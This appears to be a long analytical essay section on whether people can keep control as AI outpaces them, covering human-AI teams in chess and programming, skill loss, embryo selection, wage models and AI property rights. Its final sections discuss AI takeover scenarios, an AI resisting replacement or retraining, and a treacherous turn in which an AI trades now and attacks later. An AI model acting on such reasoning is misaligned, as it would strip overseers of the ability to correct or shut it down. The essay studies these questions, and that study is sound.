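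Lawyers call the gap between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double ten times in the 40 months the act took to come into force.

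The finished law may still have gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported in Europe, and that US state laws may also be poorly suited to such incidents. According to *Radical Optionality*, governments are tempted to wait because they are uncertain where AI is heading, but waiting also carries risks.

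A law that makes companies pay for the damage their products cause can cover products that nobody had thought of when legislators wrote it, while a rule that names a particular kind of model may be out of date within a year. Governments can also set up an agency with the power to change detailed rules. American regulators changed theirs within weeks of the flash crash, but they already had legal authority over the exchanges and years of experience with them. Few governments have anything similar for AI.

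AI could help institutions move faster too. *Building Political Superintelligence*, by a political economist whose laboratory builds experimental tools for self-government, proposes using AI to reinvent how people govern themselves. An AI system could summarise thousands of public comments on a draft law overnight, or look for loopholes before the law takes effect. This would help most where research and drafting cause the delay. But Kapoor and Narayanan blame much of the delay in the United States on procedures and the many people who can block a decision. They note that the federal government has yet to act even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and audits.

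Institutions could remove that delay too by letting AI make the decisions, but they would then be giving up the control they were meant to protect. For this reason, Narayanan objects to automating peer review, in which researchers judge each other's work. AI could take over the routine parts and leave reviewers more time to think, but if it also decided which research was good, people would lose their say over where science goes.

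## The case that people improve too, with AI tools and biological enhancement

Some people doubt that AI will become far more capable than humans, because AI systems also raise the abilities of the people who use them. They think the argument from AI's faster improvement should compare AI with people who have AI tools. A person working with this year's AI can do more than the same person could with last year's, so part of AI's improvement becomes human improvement within months.

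*How To Become A Centaur* gives a reason such a partnership might last. A centaur here is a team of a person and a computer. Intelligence has many dimensions, and people and machines are strong on different ones, so a centaur can outperform either alone. If that stayed true however good AI became, AI systems could not surpass the people who had access to them, and θ in the assisted-overseer formula would be close to 1.

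Some people also hope that embryo selection, gene editing or brain implants could raise human ability itself. The evidence on AI tools is much better, and the longest record comes from chess.

### How long human-computer teams led in chess

The world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, he played the first match of "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mix of people and programs. Two amateurs won the first large one in 2005, ahead of grandmasters, because they were better at working with their programs.

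*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves human-computer teams made between 2005 and 2008 with those of computers playing alone, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate both. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often they chose the move that program rated best, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

Human-computer teams were still ahead of unaided chess programs in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 96 games the teams led by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Part of this lead of about 40 Elo points came from luck, since the teams had the white pieces in 54 of the games and won 20 of their 24 victories in those games. One private program, running on unusually powerful computers, had an even score against the teams, which suggests that more hardware could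 already make up for the lack of a human partner.

Nickel, who directed the tournament, reports that the human players chose between moves that a program rated equally, compared the evaluations of several programs, and steered games towards an opponent's known weaknesses. He also reports that they used up time and made operating mistakes. One player had a winning move, but his programs rated it a draw because its point, a rook sacrifice, produced an advantage only about ten moves later, so he trusted them and played something else.

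In 2017 a program won a large freestyle tournament and the best human team came third. Something similar happened in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls beating opponents with opening ideas that programs could not find. Programs based on neural networks then closed most of these gaps. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. A forum post in the discussion *ELO rating* reports 126 draws and no wins in the next final, which ended with ten players sharing the title.

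The draws do not prove that people add nothing, because chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough. Near that limit, neither a better person nor a better program can win, but most work has no such limit. Even in chess, people kept adding something for well over a decade after computers overtook the best human players.

Human-AI teams may not lead for as long in other fields as they did in chess. *Cyborg periods* divides the history of each field into a human period, a "cyborg" period when teams do best, and an AI period when the human contribution is negligible or negative. In chess, programs took a long time to cross the range of human skill, and the cyborg period was long too. Where AI crosses that range as quickly as it did in Go, the cyborg period could also be short. *Cyborg periods* argues that even a brief one could be pivotal, because people would have more power than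 ever before and could use it on problems such as alignment. After that, it might be too late to change course.

### What Go players learned from AI

Professional Go players still compete without AI help, so researchers can see whether they have learned from it. A team led by Minkyu Shin used a superhuman Go program to grade decades of professional moves. According to Scientific American, the quality of play had hardly changed for 66 years, then began to improve after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also started trying new moves earlier in their games.

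Go players needed more than a loss to AI to improve. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) finds that seeing only AI's moves may have helped them little, but seeing its reasoning did seem to help. Professionals now train with AI every day. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time.

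So people's unaided skill can improve within a few years, far faster than biological evolution would allow. Go players became better than any earlier generation, but they fell further behind the AI they learned from, which improved faster. In 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Zero, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

### Whether teams beat AI outside games

Most work is less tidy than a board game, and hundreds of experiments have now compared people, AI systems and teams of both. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their 2024 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. It measures differences in performance in standard deviations so that it can combine results on different scales, such as exam marks and diagnostic accuracy.

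The 2024 version covered 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates chatbots. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises how much this depended on which of them was better. Where people were stronger than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which people working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%.

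*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that human-AI teams did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss, perhaps because people were learning to work with AI.

The update does not support that hope. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and almost none of them were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to put the average team ahead of about 70% of unaided people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

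If human ability rose in step with AI's, people should gain more from the newer, much more capable systems. The gain was 0.64 with the old systems and 0.53 with the new ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against a high θ because the two sets of experiments used different tasks. But it does suggest that teams of people and AI don't automatically improve when the AI does.

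Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that dividing the work helps. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

### How much AI speeds up programmers

Programming is probably the work that AI tools have changed most, but the change has been hard to measure. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

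The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who came back and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The true speed-up is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and others held back the tasks where AI would help most.

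*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the results and found that AI sped developers up by 6% overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer AI helped most. People's own estimates are much higher. In a May survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

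The gains may now be much larger than either trial found. According to Kwa (2026), Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Epoch AI finds that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor to an OpenAI project produces work that would take more than 24 hours without AI.

These numbers support the claim that tools can raise human output quickly. A programmer who was slower with AI in early 2025 may well have been faster with it a year later, with no change in biology. But an overseer needs more than output. If developers produce eight times as much code and read it no faster than before, they will skim most of it or not read it at all.

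### What people forget when AI does the work

People who rely on a tool may also become worse at working without it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, led by Krzysztof Budzyń, examined colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the same doctors found one in 22.4% of patients when working without the AI.

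All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. But the study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to AI at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic that tested learning directly. Fifty-two programmers worked on tasks with a software library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance.

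People who let the assistant write everything scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. The Go players also improved when they could study AI's reasoning. A company that wants its staff to keep learning could set up its tools to explain things, but explanations take time, and a rival could save that time by letting the AI do the work.

Losing a skill is harmless in some jobs. Most people can't navigate by the stars and don't need to. The loss matters more in oversight, because an overseer has to recognise mistakes that the tool misses. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths without AI is less able to notice when the AI misses one.

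### When a person adds more than approval

Suppose an AI system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share p of them right. A human reviewer can reverse any decision, and reverses a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

Suppose a reviewer reverses 60% of an AI's wrong decisions but also 10% of its right ones. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 82%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 87%, and if it is right 99% of the time, to just under 90%.

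As an AI improves, an equally skilled reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more good decisions to wrongly reverse. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, the reviewer improves the results only by reversing fewer than one in 165 good decisions. Most people could manage this only by approving nearly everything. A company that measured its reviewers by accuracy would teach them to do so, and their reviews would then have almost no effect on the outcome.

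People can still contribute when they know something the AI does not. A doctor may have noticed that a patient is frightened or not taking their pills, and a local official may know that a road on the map washed away last spring. People also decide what the work is for. An AI system can plan a bus network better than a town council, but however good it becomes at planning, the council still has to choose between faster journeys for most passengers and a stop near the hospital.

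The formula also gives every mistake the same weight. If one decision in a million would shut down a region's electricity supply, a reviewer who reliably caught it could be worth having even if they also caused thousands of needless delays. Keeping control depends less on a reviewer's effect on average performance than on their ability to recognise the rare decision that people would most regret. None of these experiments measures that ability, and a reviewer who approves correct decisions all day gets little practice at it.

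A team of a person and an AI can do better every year while the person controls less. In 2005, the amateurs who won at freestyle chess chose between their programs' suggestions and overruled them. Today, a correspondence player can get a draw by playing whatever the program recommends.

### How fast embryo selection could raise ability

If tools leave people with less to contribute, raising human ability itself might help. Hawking told the Financial Times that genetic engineering would let people "increase the complexity of our DNA", though he thought it would work too slowly to keep up with computers. Of the biological methods, embryo selection is the closest to practical use. In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score. The parents then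 choose the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain depends on how much the embryos' predicted abilities differ and on how many there are to choose from:

gain = s × k

Here s is the standard deviation of predicted ability among one couple's embryos, and k is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo exceeds the average. For two embryos k is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54, and for a hundred it is 2.51. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, sets s at 7.5 IQ points, which assumes that scientists can read nearly all the relevant genetic differences. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 points, and choosing the best of a hundred would add 18.8, less than twice as much.

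Real polygenic scores predict much less. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that choosing embryos by the scores available at the time would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, though results would vary widely. They also found that in large families with adult children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

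Companies now promise larger gains in intelligence from embryo selection. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was offering couples a gain of more than six IQ points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began openly selling embryo tests that include intelligence. Checking such predictions against the adults these embryos become will take many years.

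Dividing each gain by a generation of 30 years gives the improvement speed.

| Estimate | Points per generation | Points per year | Average time to gain 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, scores available in 2019 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 180 years |
| Heliospect's offer | 6 | 0.2 | 75 years |
| Shulman and Bostrom, best of 10 embryos | 11.5 | 0.38 | 39 years |
| Shulman and Bostrom, best of 100 embryos | 18.8 | 0.63 | 24 years |

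These rates assume that every couple uses the technique and that the gains keep adding up. Even so, the first two are slower than the twentieth-century rise in average intelligence test scores, which happened without genetic technology. Scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries, or 0.3 points a year, probably because of better schooling, nutrition and health.

IQ points and the length of tasks that AI can complete are different scales, so comparing them requires an assumption. A generous one is that every 15 IQ points doubles what a person can do. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then double human ability every 39 years. If AI's abilities double every four months, they grow more than a hundred times as fast. Even if AI's progress slowed tenfold, it would still improve more than ten times as fast as people.

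Average IQ gains could understate the effect, because a few exceptional people may contribute a large share of scientific progress. Among 100,000 ordinary children, about 135 would have an IQ above 145. A gain of 11.5 points for all of them would raise that number to nearly 1,300, while a gain of 2.5 points would raise it only to about 230. Once these children had grown up, a few thousand more brilliant researchers could make a large difference to a small field such as AI alignment.

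Shulman and Bostrom also considered a way to compress many generations into one. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them with others to make new embryos, and repeat. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Researchers have already bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi, a leader in this work, estimated in 2025 that lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away. AI could shorten the research, but the children would still need about two decades to grow up.

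### Gene editing and brain implants

Gene editing uses a molecule guided by a short strand of RNA to find a chosen place in the DNA and cut or rewrite it. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used gene editing to treat a baby named KJ Muldoon for a rare liver disease. They built the editor for his specific mutation in about six months.

Intelligence is much harder to change by gene editing than a disease with a single cause. In 2014, Cornelius Rietveld and colleagues identified three common variants associated with cognitive performance, each worth about 0.3 IQ points. At that size, a gain of 15 points would take 50 edits, and every edited variant would have to cause the difference. Many don't, and some merely sit close to the true cause on the chromosome. Gene editing has not yet been shown to raise anyone's intelligence.

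An edited embryo also takes as long to grow up as a selected one. A 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, proposes editing adults to avoid that wait. The treatment would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells safely, whereas Muldoon's had to reach only the liver. Many of the relevant genes may also have most of their effect while the brain is developing, in which case editing them in an adult would achieve little.

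Brain implants could improve much faster, because engineers can design a new model every few years. An implant's electrodes record the activity of nerve cells, and software translates it into words or movements, restoring an ability the person has lost. Francis Willett and colleagues reported in 2023 that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of a nerve disease produced 62 words a minute this way. That was more than three times the previous record for such a device but well below the roughly 160 of ordinary conversation.

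There is some evidence that brain stimulation can improve thought itself. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the patterns of activity in epilepsy patients' brains when the patients remembered something, then stimulated their brains with those patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests improved by about 35%. But few patients took part, many had impaired memory to begin with, and higher memory scores don't show that judgement improved.

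A faster connection between brains and computers might not help much either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at about ten bits of information per second, although their senses take in around a billion. If they are right, the delay is mostly in the brain, and a healthy person with an implant would still be limited by how fast they think. The implant could let them use an AI assistant without a keyboard, but that would be another human-AI team in which the person might still have little to add.

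### If AI progress slowed down

Enhancement could matter more if AI development paused long enough for it to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI and thinks more intelligent people are the best hope of eventually solving alignment. The calculation above assumes that AI keeps improving, so it does not count against this plan.

The pause would have to be long, because a child born from a selected embryo in 2027 wouldn't turn 25 until 2052. A pause of two or three years could help people write laws or test existing systems, but it would end before any such child started school. Editing adults' genes could shorten the wait, if it worked at all.

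More intelligent people would not necessarily use their abilities to make AI safer. The same abilities would help them build more capable AI, and a country that expected to have many such people might see them as a way to win the race once the pause ended. So the plan needs an agreement that lasts for decades, and countries would have to reach it before the enhanced researchers could help negotiate it.

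### How brain emulation would change the comparison

Brain emulation is the only kind of enhancement that could, in principle, improve as fast as AI. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Scientists would preserve a brain, scan it in fine detail, reconstruct its cells and connections, and simulate them on a computer. A good enough simulation would think as the original person did.

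A person whose brain was simulated on a computer would no longer depend on biological generations to improve. If the simulation ran 100 times as fast as a brain, they could do a year's thinking in less than four days. Operators could copy a skilled overseer a thousand times. Better chips would make every copy faster, and the copies could test changes to their own minds and undo the ones that failed. For such people, the sharp difference between human and machine improvement that the speed argument starts from would disappear.

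The technology for simulating a human brain is far from ready. Researchers mapped all 302 nerve cells of a small worm in 1986 and the roughly 139,000 in an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, so the size of the largest complete map doubled about every four years. The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and at that pace a complete map would take about another 80 years. Two maps are too few for a reliable forecast, and AI now does much of the tracing, so a human map could come much sooner. Scientists would also need to know how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the brain learns. A simulation based on the fly's wiring has correctly predicted which cells help the fly feed, but that is still far from reproducing a whole fly's behaviour.

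Emulation could also make things worse. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that research on it might teach engineers enough about the brain to build brain-like AI before anyone had emulated a person. Even if emulation came first, people who remained biological would still have to keep some control over minds that improved much faster than theirs. The emulated people would start out with human values, which nobody can guarantee for an AI system, but they could soon think thousands of times faster than people with ordinary brains and might change in unexpected ways.

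## The case that comparative advantage keeps people needed

People could still have something worth selling even if AI systems surpassed them at every kind of work. This argument rests on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even with a partner that makes everything less efficiently. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other output to make it than its trading partner would. If this principle kept AI systems or their owners dependent on human work, people would have some leverage however wide the capability gap became, and line 3 of the speed argument would be weaker.

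### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Suppose an AI system can make 100 designs or do 50 inspections in an hour, while a person can make one design or do two inspections. The AI is far better at both. But the AI could make two designs in the time it spends on one inspection, while the person could make only half a design in the time they spend on one.

Both sides gain if they trade one design for one inspection. In an hour, the person does two inspections and receives two designs, instead of the one they could have made alone. The AI's side gets two inspections for two designs, instead of giving up four designs to do them itself. Any price between half a design and two designs per inspection leaves both better off.

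The person's best job can change as the AI improves. If the AI became eight times as fast at inspecting but no faster at designing, an inspection would take it only a quarter as long as a design. The person would then do better to switch to designing, even after years of training as an inspector.

### Why scarce computing power could keep people in work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every job. He borrows a textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals.

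For AI, the scarce resource is computing power. In one of Smith's examples, the same amount of computing power could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The most valuable arrangement, worth $2,200 in total, is for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. If AI also made society extremely rich, patients could pay the doctor much more than they do today.

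Some readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI creates more wealth, which increases demand for AI and keeps its best uses expensive. But the price depends on the least valuable use still worth supplying. If a company could add the same amount of computing power for $50, it could profitably supply the $1,000 appointment too, and companies would keep building until such opportunities ran out. Smith expects chip factories to limit this expansion, because the cost of a new one has doubled about every four years.

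In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that his argument that people will keep good jobs depends on something limiting the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of energy or land would not protect those jobs, because people need both too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but when cars arrived, horse owners found better uses for the stables and labour that horses required. Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

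He also worries about the speed of change. AI might take over medicine, then become more valuable elsewhere a decade later, leaving medicine to people again. By then, many medical schools might have closed.

### What limits the wage

If an hour of the AI's time in the first example costs $1, each inspection by AI costs 2 cents. Nobody would pay a person more than 4 cents for the two inspections they can do in an hour. The person still gains from trade, because making designs would earn them only one cent an hour. But they could earn $20 an hour only if an hour of AI time cost $500. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, the principle implies that some human work stays valuable, but it doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or how much they will pay.

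Faster AI improvement lowers the most a person can earn, but not always what those earnings can buy. Suppose the AI becomes twice as fast at both tasks and still costs $1 an hour. The most a person can earn falls from 4 cents an hour to 2, but the cost of a design also halves, from one cent to half a cent, so an hour's work still buys four designs. The person loses buying power only for things that AI does not make cheaper, such as housing.

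### Three models of wages after full automation

Economists who model artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, disagree about how far wages would fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat wages as depending on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, focuses on resources in fixed supply. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks which work the economy must expand to keep growing, and calls that work a bottleneck.

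| Model | Computing power | Bottlenecks | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Grows exponentially and lets machines do more and more complex tasks | Tasks that only people can do, for as long as any remain | Can rise forever if enough such tasks remain, but collapse if machines can do everything |
| Barnett | Lets AI workers multiply faster than factories or roads | Factories and roads at first, then land and energy | May stay high for years, but probably fall below what a person needs to live |
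| Restrepo | Finite at any time, but grows without limit | AI eventually does all bottleneck work | Never exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker |

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable but also pushes more workers into them. In one example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, however much people save and invest.

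Even if there are always some tasks that machines can't do, wages depend on how fast automation happens. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, their formulas imply that wages eventually grow by about 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and by 18% a year if they take over 9%. If machines take over more than 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse in this model.

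Korinek and Suh also consider a society that chooses to keep some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But if scarce resources such as land or minerals account for a tenth of production, wages peak after about ten years in a scenario where they would otherwise have grown forever.

Restrepo argues that AI would eventually take over all essential work, although Ricardo's principle might suggest leaving some of it to people. Computing power keeps growing while the number of workers does not, so any essential work left to people would hold back the rest of the economy until automating it became worthwhile. People might keep less essential jobs, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, but only while their wages were too low to make automation worthwhile.

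Labour's share of income would fall towards zero as computing power grew. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers match at most 100,000 brains, so computing power is still scarce, as Smith's argument requires. But if computing power grew a billionfold, and replacing a worker took as much of it as a brain has, eight billion people would earn less than 1% of total income.

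Restrepo still finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay workers as a whole at least that much. Restrepo assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land and energy, it would have to compete with AI companies for them. He points out that wages and rents together would still rise, but that would help landlords more than tenants.

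Barnett thinks land and energy will decide the matter in the long run. His model multiplies technology, labour, capital and land, with an exponent on each of the last three:

output = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the exponents, wages fall by 94% if AI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold and nothing else changes. If factories and other capital also grow a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling A would make up for that. Barnett thinks innovation might keep wages up for years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits.

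Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay that low, because some workers die and labour becomes scarce again. AI workers might need less energy than people, so wages could fall below what keeps a person alive without making labour scarcer.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* covers the years to 2030 and includes nothing this drastic. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI and pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower, while pay in other jobs grows faster. That is a serious loss for office workers, but it leaves them far above subsistence.

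### Being paid without having a say

Low wages need not make people poor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect living standards to soar while wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as from investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* estimates that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times as rich, 1% of their wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That growth would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months. The essay's concerns are therefore about something other than material comfort.

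Workers would, however, lose their bargaining power. If the inspector who earns 4 cents an hour goes on strike, the employer can replace each hour of their work with 2.4 minutes of AI time for the same 4 cents, so the strike costs the employer nothing. Today, a few hundred air traffic controllers can ground thousands of flights, which costs airlines far more than the controllers' wages. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

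People would have much more leverage if only they could do some essential step. Korinek and Suh's assumption about which tasks remain therefore matters for control as well as for pay. A job reserved for people by law could give them a say even if a machine would do it better. Human judges, for example, could still order a company to stop using an AI system, a power that even well-paid human hairdressers would lack. But the judges would need the government to enforce their orders, and a government that no longer depended on human work might have little reason to do that.

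### When taking pays better than trading

Ricardo's principle shows that two parties can both gain from trade, but it doesn't rule out that one could gain more by taking what the other owns. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that the principle assumes both parties continue to exist and keep their property. That assumption failed for horses and for Native Americans, whose land was worth more to European settlers than trade with them was.

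Suppose the inspector works eight hours a day at 4 cents an hour, producing 32 cents' worth of inspections, and needs land and energy worth $5 a day to stay alive. The inspector and an AI system could still both benefit from trade. But if the AI system could take the land and energy at no cost, and did not care about the inspector, it would benefit more from taking them, for a gain of $4.68 a day.

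Yudkowsky uses a similar comparison to answer people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. For an AI that could collect all of it, sparing Earth's share would be like someone with $170 billion giving away $77. The person could afford it, but would do it only if they wanted to. They would not pay $77 for a biscuit sold for less elsewhere. Likewise, people could not expect to receive sunlight in exchange for work that an AI could do with fewer resources.

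A commenter quoted in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* says Yudkowsky should answer Christiano's suggestion that superintelligent AI might care about people a little. If keeping people alive took less than a billionth of the AI's resources, caring a little might be enough. But people would then survive because of the AI's aims, not their economic value, and they might have no more say than animals in a nature reserve.

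Yudkowsky's argument also depends on an AI being able to take what it wanted without losing much. But war destroys factories and power stations, and the attacker may lose. When neither side can be sure of winning, trade may be the better choice even for an AI that cares nothing about people.

### Whether legal rights could give AI a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI system is its owner's property. If a company's AI shared only 40% of its goals, the company would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The AI would then have a reason to resist, which would give people a reason to act against it first. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs:

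| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side therefore attacks, and both end up with 1,000. Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that expects its owner to delete it, because it has little left to lose. A promise of peace would not help either, since the loser of a war could not take the winner to court.

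Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has just over 5,000, more than it could have gained by attacking. AI systems would also have property to lose, so fines could deter them.

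This result depends on both sides expecting to trade for a long time. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, trade would be worth only 3,000 points on average, less than a successful attack. No number of trades would then be enough to make up the difference, although Salib and Goldstein write that valuing future gains less would generally just mean that more trades were needed.

Peace also requires trust. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If trade is worth 6,000, keeping the peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it too.

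The payoffs would also change as AI improved. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something worth buying long after AI surpasses them, partly because of comparative advantage. But the AI's side gains nothing from the trade when it pays the full 4 cents for an hour of inspections. A quickly improving AI would also have a reason to trade now and attack later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to attack early. Faster improvement therefore makes peace less stable in this model, even though it could make each trade worth more.

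For now, people own the computers an AI needs, and access to them is more valuable to it than human work. Property rights for AI could weaken that advantage. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI own its weights, the numbers set by training, and the computing resources it needs to exist, so that nobody could take them away, just as nobody may take a person's organs. The paper argues that AI systems would stay loyal to such an agreement partly because it would protect them from one another. People would accept it in the hope of keeping a lasting say in the future, but developers could then no longer lawfully switch off or retrain a system without its consent.

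### Whether owning capital would keep people in charge

If nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, as in Restrepo's model, people might keep their influence by owning it. Smith's optimism also depends on his assumption that people own AI and receive its profits, and he lists AIs owning capital among the developments that worry him. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for peace would make it legal for AIs to own capital.

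*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that people could live off AI's profits and stay in charge by default, even if they owned all the capital at the start. If the law let AI systems own capital, a small difference in saving could slowly change who owned most of it. For example, AI systems might start with 1% of the world's capital and reinvest everything they earn, while people spend part of their returns. If human wealth therefore grew 3 percentage points a year more slowly, AI systems would own half of all capital after about 150 years. If they were also better investors and the gap in growth were 10 points, it would take 46 years.

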